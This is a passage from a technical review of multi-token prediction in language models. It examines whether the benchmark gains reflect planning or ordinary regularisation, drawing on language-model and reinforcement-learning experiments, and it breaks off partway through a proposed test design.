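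Teoh and colleagues tested next-latent prediction (NextLat) by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy on eight standard language benchmarks was 58.8% for next-token prediction (NTP) and 58.7% for multi-token prediction (MTP) with either of two horizons. NextLat averaged 58.8% with a horizon of one and 59.2% with a horizon of two, so changing its horizon made as much difference as replacing NTP with the better NextLat model. They call the gains modest and inconsistent across tasks.

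All the extra objectives in that study raised next-token perplexity on web text, from 10.52 with NTP to 10.83 or 10.88 with NextLat, 10.90 or 11.00 with MTP, and 11.08 or 11.18 with joint multi-token prediction (JTP). Removing the noisy residual from MTP's gradient reverses part of this increase. Teoh found that this version, called Soft-MTP, was also more accurate than standard MTP on benchmarks at every size tested, and at the largest size it was better at mathematics and code after fine-tuning.

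### Do the gains fall where planning is needed?

Some of these benchmarks seem to require more planning than others, though none was designed to measure it. Writing code often requires planning. For example, to count the vowels in a word, a programmer usually writes `total = 0` before the loop that adds to it, so the first line depends on a later one. Multiple-choice tests require hardly any planning, and GSM8K probably requires less than code because the model writes out each step and can read it before taking the next. Gloeckle and colleagues call these "follow-your-nose" solutions.

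The broad pattern of better code and flat multiple-choice scores therefore fits the planning account. So do the results from DeepSeek and JetBrains, whose models improved on HumanEval while their average next-token loss barely changed. If those gains are real, they may come from a few important tokens, such as the choice points in Gloeckle and colleagues' argument.

The detailed results fit a planning explanation less well. JetBrains' model gained 10.4 points on HumanEval and nothing on MBPP, although both test the writing of short functions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, it gained 3.6 points in one format and lost 0.4 in another, so the extra loss may have helped it handle the answer format. At 7 billion parameters, TOP's largest gain over NTP on the general benchmarks was on TriviaQA, which tests memory for facts. TOP scored 30.9% and NTP 24.3%. Gloeckle and colleagues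 found small gains in summarising text, where planning might help, but the two-token model's average gain shrank from 0.51 to 0.28 points as training data grew from 200 to 500 billion tokens.

Code may also benefit because it is easier to predict. When drafting several tokens at a time, Gloeckle and colleagues' four-token model produced 3.5 usable tokens per pass on code and 3.1 on Wikipedia text. More predictable targets should give the trunk a less noisy training signal, whether or not it learns to plan.

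One experiment came closer to testing whether models trained with multi-token prediction (MTP) learn to work ahead. On polynomial arithmetic, MTP improved small models' accuracy more than making them three times larger did. Five or ten pause tokens were then added before the answer, which gave the models extra positions for computation. A model that had learned to work ahead should gain more from these positions than one that hadn't, but MTP's advantage stayed about the same.

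### One training run per model

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so JetBrains' gain of 10.4 points amounts to 17 problems, and the 9.2-point gain in DeepSeek's larger model amounts to 15. A model that solves half the problems could easily score four points higher or lower on another 164 similar problems. Changing only the random starting point of training would add further variation.

DeepSeek's report also describes a separate ablation that changed only how the model distributes work among its experts. In the larger model, HumanEval rose from 40.2% to 46.3%, and GSM8K rose by 3.8 points, more than twice its gain from MTP. The new method may be better, but it has no obvious connection to planning, so forecasting isn't needed to explain gains of this size.

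DeepSeek, JetBrains and the TOP study give no error bars for these scores. Gloeckle and colleagues give 90% intervals, but calculated them by resampling the test problems, which leaves out variation between training runs. For the 7-billion-parameter code models, they also used the test scores to choose each model's sampling temperature (how random its choices are). Mahajan and colleagues report standard errors over three seeds. Several of these are exactly zero on multiple-choice tests, which would be very unlikely for separately trained models, so the seeds probably changed only how answers were sampled. Even by these standard errors, FSP's 0.9-point lead over NTP on MATH is well within the noise, though MTP's 3.8-point loss on GSM8K is not.

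The code gains are more convincing together than separately. Scores on HumanEval or HumanEval+ improved in four of the five comparisons in the table, across three separate teams, and in Gloeckle and colleagues' largest models. But developers who have decided to use MTP have a reason to publish ablations that favour it.

### Adoption for speed

Many recent models use multi-token prediction. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, among others, and *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) adds MiMo, LongCat and Qwen3-Next. This popularity is weak evidence that the method improves representations, because the module that predicts the extra tokens can also speed up generation by drafting tokens. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the main model accepts 80% to 90% of the module's drafts for the second token, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

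Developers want different benefits from MTP. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, notes that DeepSeek's report treats MTP mainly as a training objective and drafting as optional. Step 3.5 Flash keeps three extra modules for generation. NVIDIA gave Nemotron 3 Ultra a further training phase to bring the extra heads' predictions closer to the model's own next-token predictions, which directly helps drafting.

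A model that drafts well isn't necessarily better at other tasks. In the TOP study at 7 billion parameters, the DeepSeek-style model drafted best, with about three accepted tokens per pass on Wikipedia text, against 2.4 for parallel MTP and 1.5 for TOP. After further training on mathematics, however, TOP scored highest on GSM8K and the DeepSeek-style design scored lowest, at 7.5%, perhaps because of overfitting.

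## Could ordinary regularisation explain the gains?

Regularisation could explain much of the benefit of multi-token prediction (MTP) on small datasets that a model sees many times. It is a weaker explanation for gains when the model sees the data only once, and it can't explain why next-token prediction (NTP) fails on path-star graphs even when every training graph is new.

If MTP works only as a regulariser, its advantage should grow as a model is trained repeatedly on the same text, because repetition causes overfitting. The advantage should shrink once the baseline has well-tuned weight decay or noise. An extra loss whose targets carry no information about the future should also help about as much as MTP.

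### What a regulariser does to the loss

Random-token replacement is a regulariser that adds no information about the future. During training, it swaps some input tokens for random ones, while the model still has to predict the true next token. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested it on models with 336 million parameters, using 7.4 million tokens of Korean or Japanese web text and replacing 15% of the input tokens. With two passes over the data, replacement raised the lowest held-out loss by 0.06 in both languages. With eight passes, it lowered that loss by 0.17 in Korean and 0.10 in Japanese, though the Korean result varied widely between runs.

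The reason is easiest to see in an artificial text where each token depends only on the one before it, $c$. The model can't be sure that the $c$ it sees is genuine, so its best prediction is a blend:

$$Q_c = \alpha_c P_c + (1-\alpha_c)\,\pi.$$

Here $P_c$ is the true distribution of the token after $c$, $\pi$ is the average distribution of tokens in the corpus, and $\alpha_c$ is the probability that $c$ is genuine. Mixing $\pi$ into the predictions makes them less accurate from the start. It also makes them depend less on chance patterns in the training text, but this helps only once the model has begun to memorise those patterns.

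Shin and Kim generated such a text themselves, so they knew its entropy $H$, the lowest loss any model could reach. They split the final loss into

$$L_{\text{final}} = H + (L_{\text{abund}} - H) + (L_{\min} - L_{\text{abund}}) + (L_{\text{final}} - L_{\min}),$$

where $L_{\text{abund}}$ is the loss of the same model trained on abundant data and $L_{\min}$ is its lowest loss on the small dataset. The last term is the rise caused by overfitting. On a moderately predictable text, replacement cut that rise from 4.78 to 2.02 but increased the loss with abundant data by 0.05. An objective that taught the model something useful about the text should instead be able to lower the loss with abundant data.

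*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different regulariser, which splits the same words into different tokens each time the model reads them. The regulariser raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte after one pass and 0.010 after four, but lowered it by 0.022 after eight and 0.154 after sixteen.

The size of the model matters too. In the simplest scaling law from *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, overfitting adds this penalty to the loss:

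$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ the number of different training tokens, $R$ the number of passes after the first, and $P$ a constant that depends on the training settings. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced $P$ by about 70%. In a single pass $R$ is zero, so there is no effect of repeated data for a regulariser to remove.

### Later tokens against random ones

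Chen and colleagues came closest to comparing future targets directly with noise. They trained their model of 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens for 100 passes, and for longer if the held-out loss had not yet started to rise. In one of their methods, offset prediction, they drew an offset $i$ for each stretch of text, put a marker for that offset at the beginning, and trained the model to predict the token $i$ places ahead. They drew the offset either uniformly or with a preference for near tokens:

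$$P(i) \propto e^{-(i-1)}.$$

When offsets range up to five, the target is the ordinary next token for 64% of the stretches in the near-weighted version and 20% in the uniform version.

| Training method | Lowest held-out loss | Reached at pass |
|---|---|---|
| NTP | 4.015 | 16 |
| Offsets up to 5, uniform | 4.016 | 32 |
| Offsets up to 2, uniform | 3.890 | 24 |
| Offsets up to 5, mostly near | 3.870 | 60 |
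| Half of the texts reversed | 3.910 | 32 |
| 15% of input tokens hidden | 3.910 | 28 |
| 15% of input tokens replaced at random | 3.841 | 28 |

Random replacement lowered the loss more than any version of offset prediction did, although it trains the model to predict only the next token. Reversing half of the texts, which trains the model to predict earlier tokens from later ones, gave almost three quarters of the improvement that the best offset method gave. The main methods also ranked in the same order after Chen and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate to zero, with losses of 4.000 for next-token prediction, 3.870 for near-weighted offsets and 3.826 for random replacement.

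These results fit the explanation that later tokens help by making the task harder and more varied, but they don't prove it, because two methods can lower the same loss for different reasons. The uniform version with offsets of up to five gives a small hint that the model learned something from later tokens. By pass 32, it had used each text for next-token prediction only about six times on average, yet it matched the loss that NTP reached after sixteen passes. Training on later tokens seems to have made up for some of the missing next-token training, which meaningless targets could hardly have done.

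Combining the methods didn't distinguish between the explanations either. Near-weighted offsets with 15% random replacement reached a loss of 3.995, much worse than either method alone. Chen and colleagues think the noise corrupts the nearby words that offset prediction relies on, but the two methods together may also have regularised the model too strongly. With replacement reduced to 5% and half of the texts reversed, the combination reached 3.805, the lowest loss before the learning rate was lowered.

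The weight decay was 0.033, about a hundredth of the best value that Kim and colleagues found for larger models on 200 million tokens. All the methods might therefore have gained much less over a well-tuned baseline. The model and dataset were also tiny by current standards.

Offset prediction also differs from MTP in ways that matter for planning. The later token replaces the usual target, so no hidden state has to serve several heads at once. The marker also specifies which token the model must predict, so when the target is the next token, training does not particularly reward computing later ones in advance.

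Chen and colleagues didn't measure planning. On five multiple-choice tests, near-weighted offset prediction averaged 43.3%, random replacement 42.5% and next-token prediction 41.0%. But without COPA, a short test of cause and effect, random replacement averages higher than offset prediction.

### A precedent from diffusion models

Research on diffusion models shows how easily a poorly regularised baseline can make another objective look better. Several teams had found that diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden tokens, beat ordinary next-token models when both reread a small dataset. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with models of 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens of web text:

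| Weight decay | Next-token model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's advantage disappeared. The diffusion model's reported losses are upper bounds on its true loss, so the last row doesn't show that it was worse. Xu, Wu and colleagues tuned the next-token model's weight decay together with its learning rate and number of passes, so weight decay may not account for all of that model's improvement.

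*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with models of about 600 million parameters, trained for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. The next-token model averaged 46.8% on six benchmarks and the diffusion model 48.1%. When the next-token model's weight decay was raised from 0.1 to 0.5, it averaged almost 50%. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, it averaged 51.3%. However, the paper reports no results for an equally regularised diffusion model, so the experiment shows only that the original next-token baseline was weak.

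Some of MTP's gains could come from the same problem. The comparison with diffusion training is only suggestive, though, because diffusion training hides parts of the input, whereas MTP leaves the input unchanged and adds targets.

Even if MTP beat a well-tuned baseline, the gain might not come from predicting later tokens. Xu, Wu and colleagues added a second loss to next-token models that already had strong weight decay. For this loss, the model read each text again with random tokens hidden and predicted the next tokens as usual. This lowered the held-out loss at all five model sizes, by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. The largest model also improved on six of eight benchmark measures, including a gain of 10.2 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. An auxiliary loss without later tokens as targets can therefore improve a well-regularised model, and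 can raise a benchmark score by about as much as MTP has raised HumanEval scores. The second reading also uses extra compute, which may account for part of the gain.

### Extra losses with nothing to teach

An uninformative-target control keeps the extra loss but uses targets that carry no useful information. *ALOHA* (2019) describes an early example from computer security. The main task was to recognise malicious files, and the extra targets included the number of antivirus companies that had flagged each file. At one false alarm per thousand harmless files, the model detected 92.2% of malicious files with all the extra targets and 86.4% without them.

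To test whether regularisation alone explained the gains, the researchers replaced the useful targets with a random bit for each file, or with a copy of the main label in one of two forms. None of these produced a significant improvement, which suggests that an extra loss needs informative targets to help. But the random bit was a weak control, because the model soon learned to output 0.5 for every file, and the extra loss then had little effect on its hidden layers. By contrast, later tokens in a text are partly predictable, so MTP continues to train the trunk to predict them.

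The content of the targets mattered much less in a language-model experiment. *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing* (2026) trained a model with an extra loss for predicting a vector computed from the current token. Shuffling the targets, so that each token was paired with another token's vector, raised the held-out loss by only 0.003. The loss rose in all three runs, so the correct pairing did help a little. However, two other auxiliary losses stayed on throughout and may have compensated for the wrong targets. The shuffled vectors also came from real tokens, so they were more structured than random bits.

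### Gains in a single pass

The regularisation account predicts that MTP's advantage will grow as the training data is repeated. The code models of Gloeckle and colleagues showed the opposite on the MBPP exercises, where MTP's advantage was 3.8 points after 0.8 passes over the data and 2.4 points after four. But the four-pass run covered a trillion tokens and the 0.8-pass run 200 billion, so the baseline also had five times as much training in which to catch up.

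Four passes over such a large corpus should also cause very little overfitting. The token counts imply about 250 billion unique tokens, so for a model with 7 billion parameters, $R \cdot N/U$ is $3 \times 7/250$, or about 0.08. For Chen and colleagues' NTP model at its best point, it is $15 \times 150/75 = 30$, more than 300 times as much. This comparison is rough, because the scaling law comes from models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on web text. Still, the smaller gain after four passes is weak evidence against the regularisation explanation, because even the longer run should have had little overfitting for a regulariser to reduce.

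MTP also helped before the models had read all their training data once, which is stronger evidence against the regularisation explanation. The largest gain, 13 points on MBPP for the model that predicts eight bytes at a time, came after half a pass through the data. The model could still have overfitted somewhat if the corpus contained many near-copies, and code is unusually repetitive. Shin and Kim found that a collection of Go programs compressed to 9% of its original size, compared with 19% to 47% for web text in various languages. But near-copies alone seem unlikely to account for so large a gain.

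MTP's effect on perplexity doesn't show whether it acts as a regulariser. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* trained models for about one pass or less and measured their perplexity on Lambada, a test in which the model must predict the last word of a passage. At 7 billion parameters, MTP raised perplexity from 7.97 to 8.99. Regularisation is supposed to improve predictions on new text, but random replacement made them worse until overfitting set in, so a regulariser would also raise perplexity in a single pass. The increase would also occur if the model lacked the capacity to predict several tokens well.

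The higher perplexity makes it hard to attribute the better code in runs of this kind to reduced overfitting. If MTP had prevented overfitting, the models should have predicted new text better. A broader version of the regularisation account could still be right. Almost any demanding extra loss might help a model learn more useful features, even without overfitting. We can test that idea by comparing informative with uninformative targets, but not by comparing runs with different numbers of passes over the training data.

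Token order prediction (TOP) fits the narrower account less well. It lowered Lambada perplexity at all three model sizes. For the smallest model, with 340 million parameters, TOP reduced perplexity from 30.3 to 28.8, even though training covered only about half of the available text. In further runs at this size, increasing TOP's share of the total loss from 10% to 90% generally improved benchmark scores. With so little repetition, a pure regulariser should instead work best when it is very weak.

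TOP's target gives most of its weight to the next token and spreads the rest over tokens that follow soon after. This resembles label smoothing, a common regulariser that moves some of the target's weight to other tokens regardless of the text. Comparing the two would show whether it matters that TOP's additional tokens actually appear soon afterwards in the text.

### Fixed graphs and fresh graphs

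Bachmann and Nagarajan trained their models on a fixed set of path-star graphs. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the resulting failure as memorising the correct first step for each graph. This is a form of overfitting, so a regulariser might seem to be the remedy.

Frydenlund's experiments show that regularisation can't solve the problem just by preventing memorisation. Next-token prediction (NTP) models still failed after training on 100 million newly generated graphs, even though they gained nothing by memorising a graph they would not see again.

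*The Belief State Transformer* offers a different explanation. Once a model has learned the Clever Hans shortcut, finding the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A model that doesn't use every bit can do no better than guess.

Overfitting may still affect comparisons between objectives when the training set is fixed, as in Teoh and colleagues' path-star experiments and Huang and colleagues' 3-SAT test, especially if researchers measure accuracy only at the end of training. For example, in Shin and Kim's results on Korean text, random replacement reduced the lowest loss during training by only 0.06, but reduced the loss at the end of 22 passes by 0.93.

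Noise can also help on path-star graphs for a reason unrelated to overfitting. Hiding or replacing some of the correct earlier nodes let Frydenlund's NTP models solve some fresh graphs. This method is almost the same as Chen and colleagues' random replacement, and on fresh graphs it probably works by making the shortcut unreliable.

In ordinary text, random replacement may similarly stop a model from relying too heavily on the last few words, so its success in Chen and colleagues' experiments doesn't show that reduced memorisation caused all of the gains. It also isn't a neutral substitute for MTP in a test of planning, because both methods can remove a shortcut.

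### Model size, gradients and tuning

Gloeckle and colleagues' MTP models have shallower trunks, but this is unlikely to explain the models' gains on fresh data. A smaller trunk could help on heavily repeated data, because larger models overfit more. In other comparisons, the MTP model is larger. In the path-star experiments of *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, for example, the four-token MTP model had 19.6 million parameters and the NTP model had 14.2 million.

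An extra loss can also make the total gradient larger. *ALOHA* tested this by adding an exact copy of the main target, which increased the gradient without adding information, and found no improvement.

Language model training usually uses a version of the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so doubling the whole loss changes very little. Adding a different loss has more effect because both losses then contribute to each step. If their gradients are equally large and consist mostly of unrelated noise, the next-token part of the step shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 30%. In AdamW, a common version of Adam, weight decay stays as strong as before. An extra loss could therefore act like a lower learning rate combined with relatively stronger weight decay, whatever its targets are.

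Using the same settings for both models doesn't remove this problem, because the best settings may differ between them. Xu, Wu and colleagues tuned their settings for the model without the second loss and kept them when they added it, which probably made the gain smaller than it could have been. In Teoh and colleagues' path-star experiments, the choice of weight decay may instead have favoured the methods that predict several steps ahead over next-token prediction.

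## What has reinforcement learning shown about the same question?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward, such as points in a game. Researchers have added auxiliary losses that train agents to predict rewards, observations or their own later hidden states. These losses often make agents learn faster, but agents can also learn to plan without them. The evidence on planning is clearer for these agents than for text models, because researchers can compare the plan they read from an agent's hidden states with the moves it then makes.

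### Predicting rewards, pixels and hidden states

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, an agent that learns to act in three-dimensional mazes from images. UNREAL is a standard agent with three added training tasks. It learns to predict whether the next frame will bring a positive, negative or zero reward, learns which actions most change the pixels in each part of the screen, and trains further on recent experience to predict total future reward. Across 13 levels, the average score rose from 54% to 87% of an expert human's. UNREAL matched the standard agent's best score with about a tenth as much experience.

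On three of the maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues compared different targets, tuning the settings for each. Learning to control pixel changes worked best, followed by predicting the next change. Reconstructing the image sped up early learning but led to a lower final score than using no auxiliary loss. The benefit therefore depended on what the target contained, which is hard to explain by regularisation alone. However, the best target involved learning how to act, which has no equivalent in next-token prediction (NTP).

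Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, trained agents to predict their own hidden states up to five steps ahead, given the actions they took. Next-latent prediction (NextLat) adapts this idea for language models. Schwarzer and colleagues tested their method, SPR, on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play per game. In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches a human expert. All four agents trained on randomly shifted and recoloured images.

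| Auxiliary loss | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.480 | 0.346 |
| Match hidden states for two altered copies of the same image | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| Predict one step ahead | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| Predict up to five steps ahead | 0.704 | 0.415 |

The agent in the second row was trained with the same kind of loss but didn't have to predict the future, and most of the gain in the mean score disappeared. Schwarzer and colleagues warn that a handful of games largely determine the medians, which makes them harder to interpret. Their results suggest that predicting several steps ahead helps an agent learn from little experience. They don't show that the agent plans, because it never used its prediction network to compare possible actions.

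### Which features these losses favour

Suppose a taxi serves four stops, two on each bank of a river. Each ride ends on the same bank with 90% probability and on the other bank with 10%, and the two stops on a bank are equally likely. A feature is a number that the hidden state assigns to each stop. If a feature is +1 on the left bank and −1 on the right, its expected value after a ride from the left bank is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a feature is +1 at one left-bank stop, −1 at the other and 0 elsewhere, its expected value after any ride is 0. Knowing which bank the taxi is on therefore helps predict where it will be next, but also knowing the exact stop doesn't improve the prediction.

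The transition matrix $P$ lists the probability of moving from each stop to each other stop. The two features are eigenvectors of $P$, which means that one ride multiplies each of them by a fixed number, its eigenvalue $\lambda$. Here the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0. *R2R2* (2026) points out that every such matrix also has an eigenvalue of 1. The corresponding feature is the same at every stop, so it contains no information about the taxi's position.

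Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, studied agents with many extra heads that all predict total future reward. The heads discount rewards by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. They learn by bootstrapping, which means that each prediction moves towards the next reward plus the discounted prediction one step later. If the heads have fixed random weights and the agent finds no reward, the features $\Phi$ change as

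$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi.$$

A feature with eigenvalue $\lambda$ then shrinks at the rate $1 - \gamma\lambda$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the rate is 0.28 for the bank feature and 1 for the exact-stop feature. After ten units of time, about 6% of the bank feature remains and less than 0.01% of the exact-stop feature. Persistent features come to dominate, but all features shrink toward zero. This shrinkage, called representation collapse, is a particular risk in games where rewards are rare.

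Random targets can prevent it. Lyle and Rowland gave each head its own randomly chosen reward function, so the heads had to predict a total of made-up rewards. The features then settle at

$$\Phi_\infty = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} Z,$$

where $Z$ is random. The inverse matrix multiplies the bank feature by $1/0.28$, or about 3.6, and the exact-stop feature by 1. The targets therefore contain information about the future even though the rewards are arbitrary, because the total depends on where the taxi goes next. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) likewise describes the resulting features as dependent on the random rewards but biased towards the main components of the transition matrix. An uninformative-target control for language models would have to avoid this kind of randomness.

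Random rewards may also help because they occur more often. *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020) describes made-up rewards of this kind as much less sparse than the games' own rewards. In Lyle and Rowland's Atari tests, random rewards generally helped where real rewards were rare, especially in Montezuma's Revenge, but made training unstable in Seaquest. The theory also depends on the heads' weights staying fixed. When Lyle and Rowland let the weights change in a small grid world, a feature resembled a persistent pattern early in training but later became a rapidly alternating one.

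### Why predicting hidden states can fail

An agent that predicts its own hidden states can reach zero error by making them all identical. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert A^\top \Phi^\top x - \mathrm{sg}[\Phi^\top y] \big\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ and $y$ mark the current and next states, $A$ is the predictor and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the same stop-gradient as in NextLat. They found that two conditions together prevent collapse. Training must use the stop-gradient, and the predictor must learn fast enough to remain the best possible one for the current features.

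Once the predictor is as good as it can be, its remaining errors are uncorrelated with the current features. Each update to the features is then at right angles to all of them, so the features rotate together without shrinking or merging. This is exactly true only for infinitely small updates. In simulations with small but finite updates, the features began to collapse when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor.

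Schwarzer and colleagues saw similar failures in Atari. Without a separate target network or a stop-gradient, SPR's median score fell from 0.415 to 0.278. SPR's loss compares only the directions of the hidden states. Replacing it with plain squared distance lowered the median to 0.040, barely better than random play.

If both conditions hold and $P$ is symmetric, meaning the taxi is as likely to go from one stop to another as to make the reverse trip, training moves the features towards the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Predicting $n$ steps ahead replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda$ with $\lambda^n$, which favours persistent features even more. Over five steps, a feature with an eigenvalue of 0.8 keeps about a third of its strength, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.4 keeps about 1%.

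Training can stall before it reaches these features, and without symmetry it can move away from them. Text and the routes in a path-star graph both run in one direction, so the theory is least reliable for the cases most relevant to this question.

Even where the theory holds, persistent features may not be enough for planning, because the matrix $P$ describes where the agent goes under its present behaviour, and planning may require knowing what would follow from an action the agent rarely takes. Predictors that receive the action as input, like SPR's, can learn some of these consequences, but only for actions that appear in the agent's experience.

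### Agents that plan without a future-prediction loss

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward, without being trained to predict later boards or hidden states. Its network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 numbers for each square of an 8 × 8 board.

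Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on the result. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that the agent would never do so.

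The probes had F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.94 for each of the four push directions when given the second layer's hidden states at a square and its eight neighbours. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Probes given the same nine squares of the board itself scored 0.40 to 0.42. Part of this gap arises simply because the network brings information from the rest of the board to each square, so the probes alone don't establish planning.

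Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one. They took the vectors that the probes had learned and added them to the hidden state, marking the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the right direction. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added vectors from untrained probes. The figures are success rates:

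| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes' results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, but the trained probes did better in every case. After successful interventions, the probes often decoded a new route from the hidden state, so the agent seemed to have changed its plan as well as its next move.

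The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples. In one level, it first planned to push a box through a corridor, which would have blocked its own way, and then switched to a longer route. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five moves before acting, the plans in its hidden state became more accurate. As these plans emerged during training, the agent also began to solve more levels when given this extra time.

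Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network's hidden state holds 96 numbers, called channels, for every square, and 59 of these channels stored future moves. When they erased what those 59 had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, whereas doing it to 37 chosen at random from the 59 lowered it by 41.3%.

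The network's weights extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. At an obstacle, they produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase it, so another route can replace it. Stronger routes also suppress weaker, conflicting ones. The network therefore compares routes, which satisfies the most demanding of the four claims about planning. Part of the mechanism is a learned model of how each move changes a position. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other networks they trained independently.

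Planning in Sokoban therefore doesn't require a future-prediction loss. But the network did learn to make one forecast, of total future reward. This forecast is a single number that doesn't specify any moves, so it may have helped the network learn the route but can't have taught it directly. Bush and colleagues' agent also trained on 250 million moves, and neither study tested whether an auxiliary loss would have produced the same planning with less experience.

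### Predicting actions from video

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Planning with Auxiliary Tasks and Multi-token Prediction*, applied multi-token prediction (MTP) to a planning task without reinforcement learning. Their model watches someone partway through a job such as assembling a sofa, reads the goal and writes the next three or four actions. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on instructional videos, with four extra heads. They also tried auxiliary tasks such as naming the person's goal. The table shows how often every action was correct:

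| Training | Three actions | Four actions |
|---|---|---|
| NTP | 25.7% | 17.5% |
| NTP and auxiliary tasks | 27.9% | 18.8% |
| MTP | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| MTP and auxiliary tasks | 29.1% | 20.5% |

MTP added 1.2 to 2.0 points. Zhang and colleagues describe it both as a mild form of planning and as "an additional regularizer". To find the source of the gain, they stopped the extra heads from predicting beyond the end of the current action. With the auxiliary tasks included, this version scored 28.1% on three actions and 20.0% on four. Predicting across actions therefore accounted for most of MTP's gain on three actions but less than a third on four. The differences are small and could be partly due to chance.

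Zhang and colleagues also found that small heads worked better than larger ones (29.1% versus 28.2% on three actions). They suggest that small heads make the shared trunk change more, as supporters of weak heads would expect.

Predicting future object states didn't help consistently. The model received the upcoming actions and had to describe the objects after each one, for example a sofa cover stretched over its frame. Adding this task raised the score by 0.1 points on three actions and lowered it by 1.0 on four. This was a weak test of whether predicting future states helps, because the model didn't have to work out which actions came next, and another language model had written the target descriptions from the action names and the goal, without seeing the video.

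### Lessons for language models

The Sokoban results suggest that researchers could miss a plan by looking for it in the wrong form. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the agent's whole hidden state to predict its action one to ten moves ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes trained on the board. The agent stored its plan as a map of directions rather than a numbered list of moves. Most probes of language models predict the token a fixed number of places ahead, so they could miss a plan for what to write that doesn't specify the exact position of each word.

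The large gains in learning speed are less likely to carry over to language models. A game may give no reward for thousands of moves, so an auxiliary loss can supply most of the training signal. A language model receives a next-token loss at every position, which leaves less for another loss to add. That frequent signal probably also makes collapse less of a danger for methods such as NextLat. When Teoh and colleagues removed NextLat's stop-gradient, they saw no failure like SPR's.

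The Sokoban result also depends on how the agent learns. The agent has to continue from the positions its own bad pushes create, so its reward depends directly on choosing well early on. A language model trained with teacher forcing never has to continue from its own mistakes, which weakens the pressure to plan. Reinforcement learning after pre-training restores some of that pressure because the reward depends on text the model wrote. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to correct its own reasoning through such training.

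The Sokoban network's design also suits search. It applies the same weights to every square several times per move, so once it has learned to extend a route by one square, it can extend it by many. Taufeeque and colleagues got a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level by strengthening the weights that extend routes. A standard transformer has different weights in each layer and runs each layer once per token, so it may have to learn the same search step separately in several layers. An auxiliary loss that trains those steps directly could therefore matter more for a transformer than for the Sokoban agent.

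## How should the claim be tested?

One experiment on small models could distinguish between most of the explanations for what multi-token prediction (MTP) does. Researchers would train the same network in five ways and score the steps that require looking ahead separately from those that don't. They would then alter the trained models' hidden states to find out what each choice depends on. Several teams have done parts of this, but the complete design, the controls matched to MTP, and the interventions on pairs of models are proposals.

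### Five ways to train one network

Each network has a trunk and three output layers, each with its own weights, that predict the next token and the two after it. The output layers are linear, as in the experiments of Huang and colleagues, so they can't do the search themselves. After training, researchers discard the two extra output layers, which leaves five models of identical design.

| Training | What it isolates | Done before? |
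|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction (NTP) with tuned weight decay and noise | Ordinary regularisation | Mostly on text |
| MTP | The whole effect of predicting later tokens | Yes |
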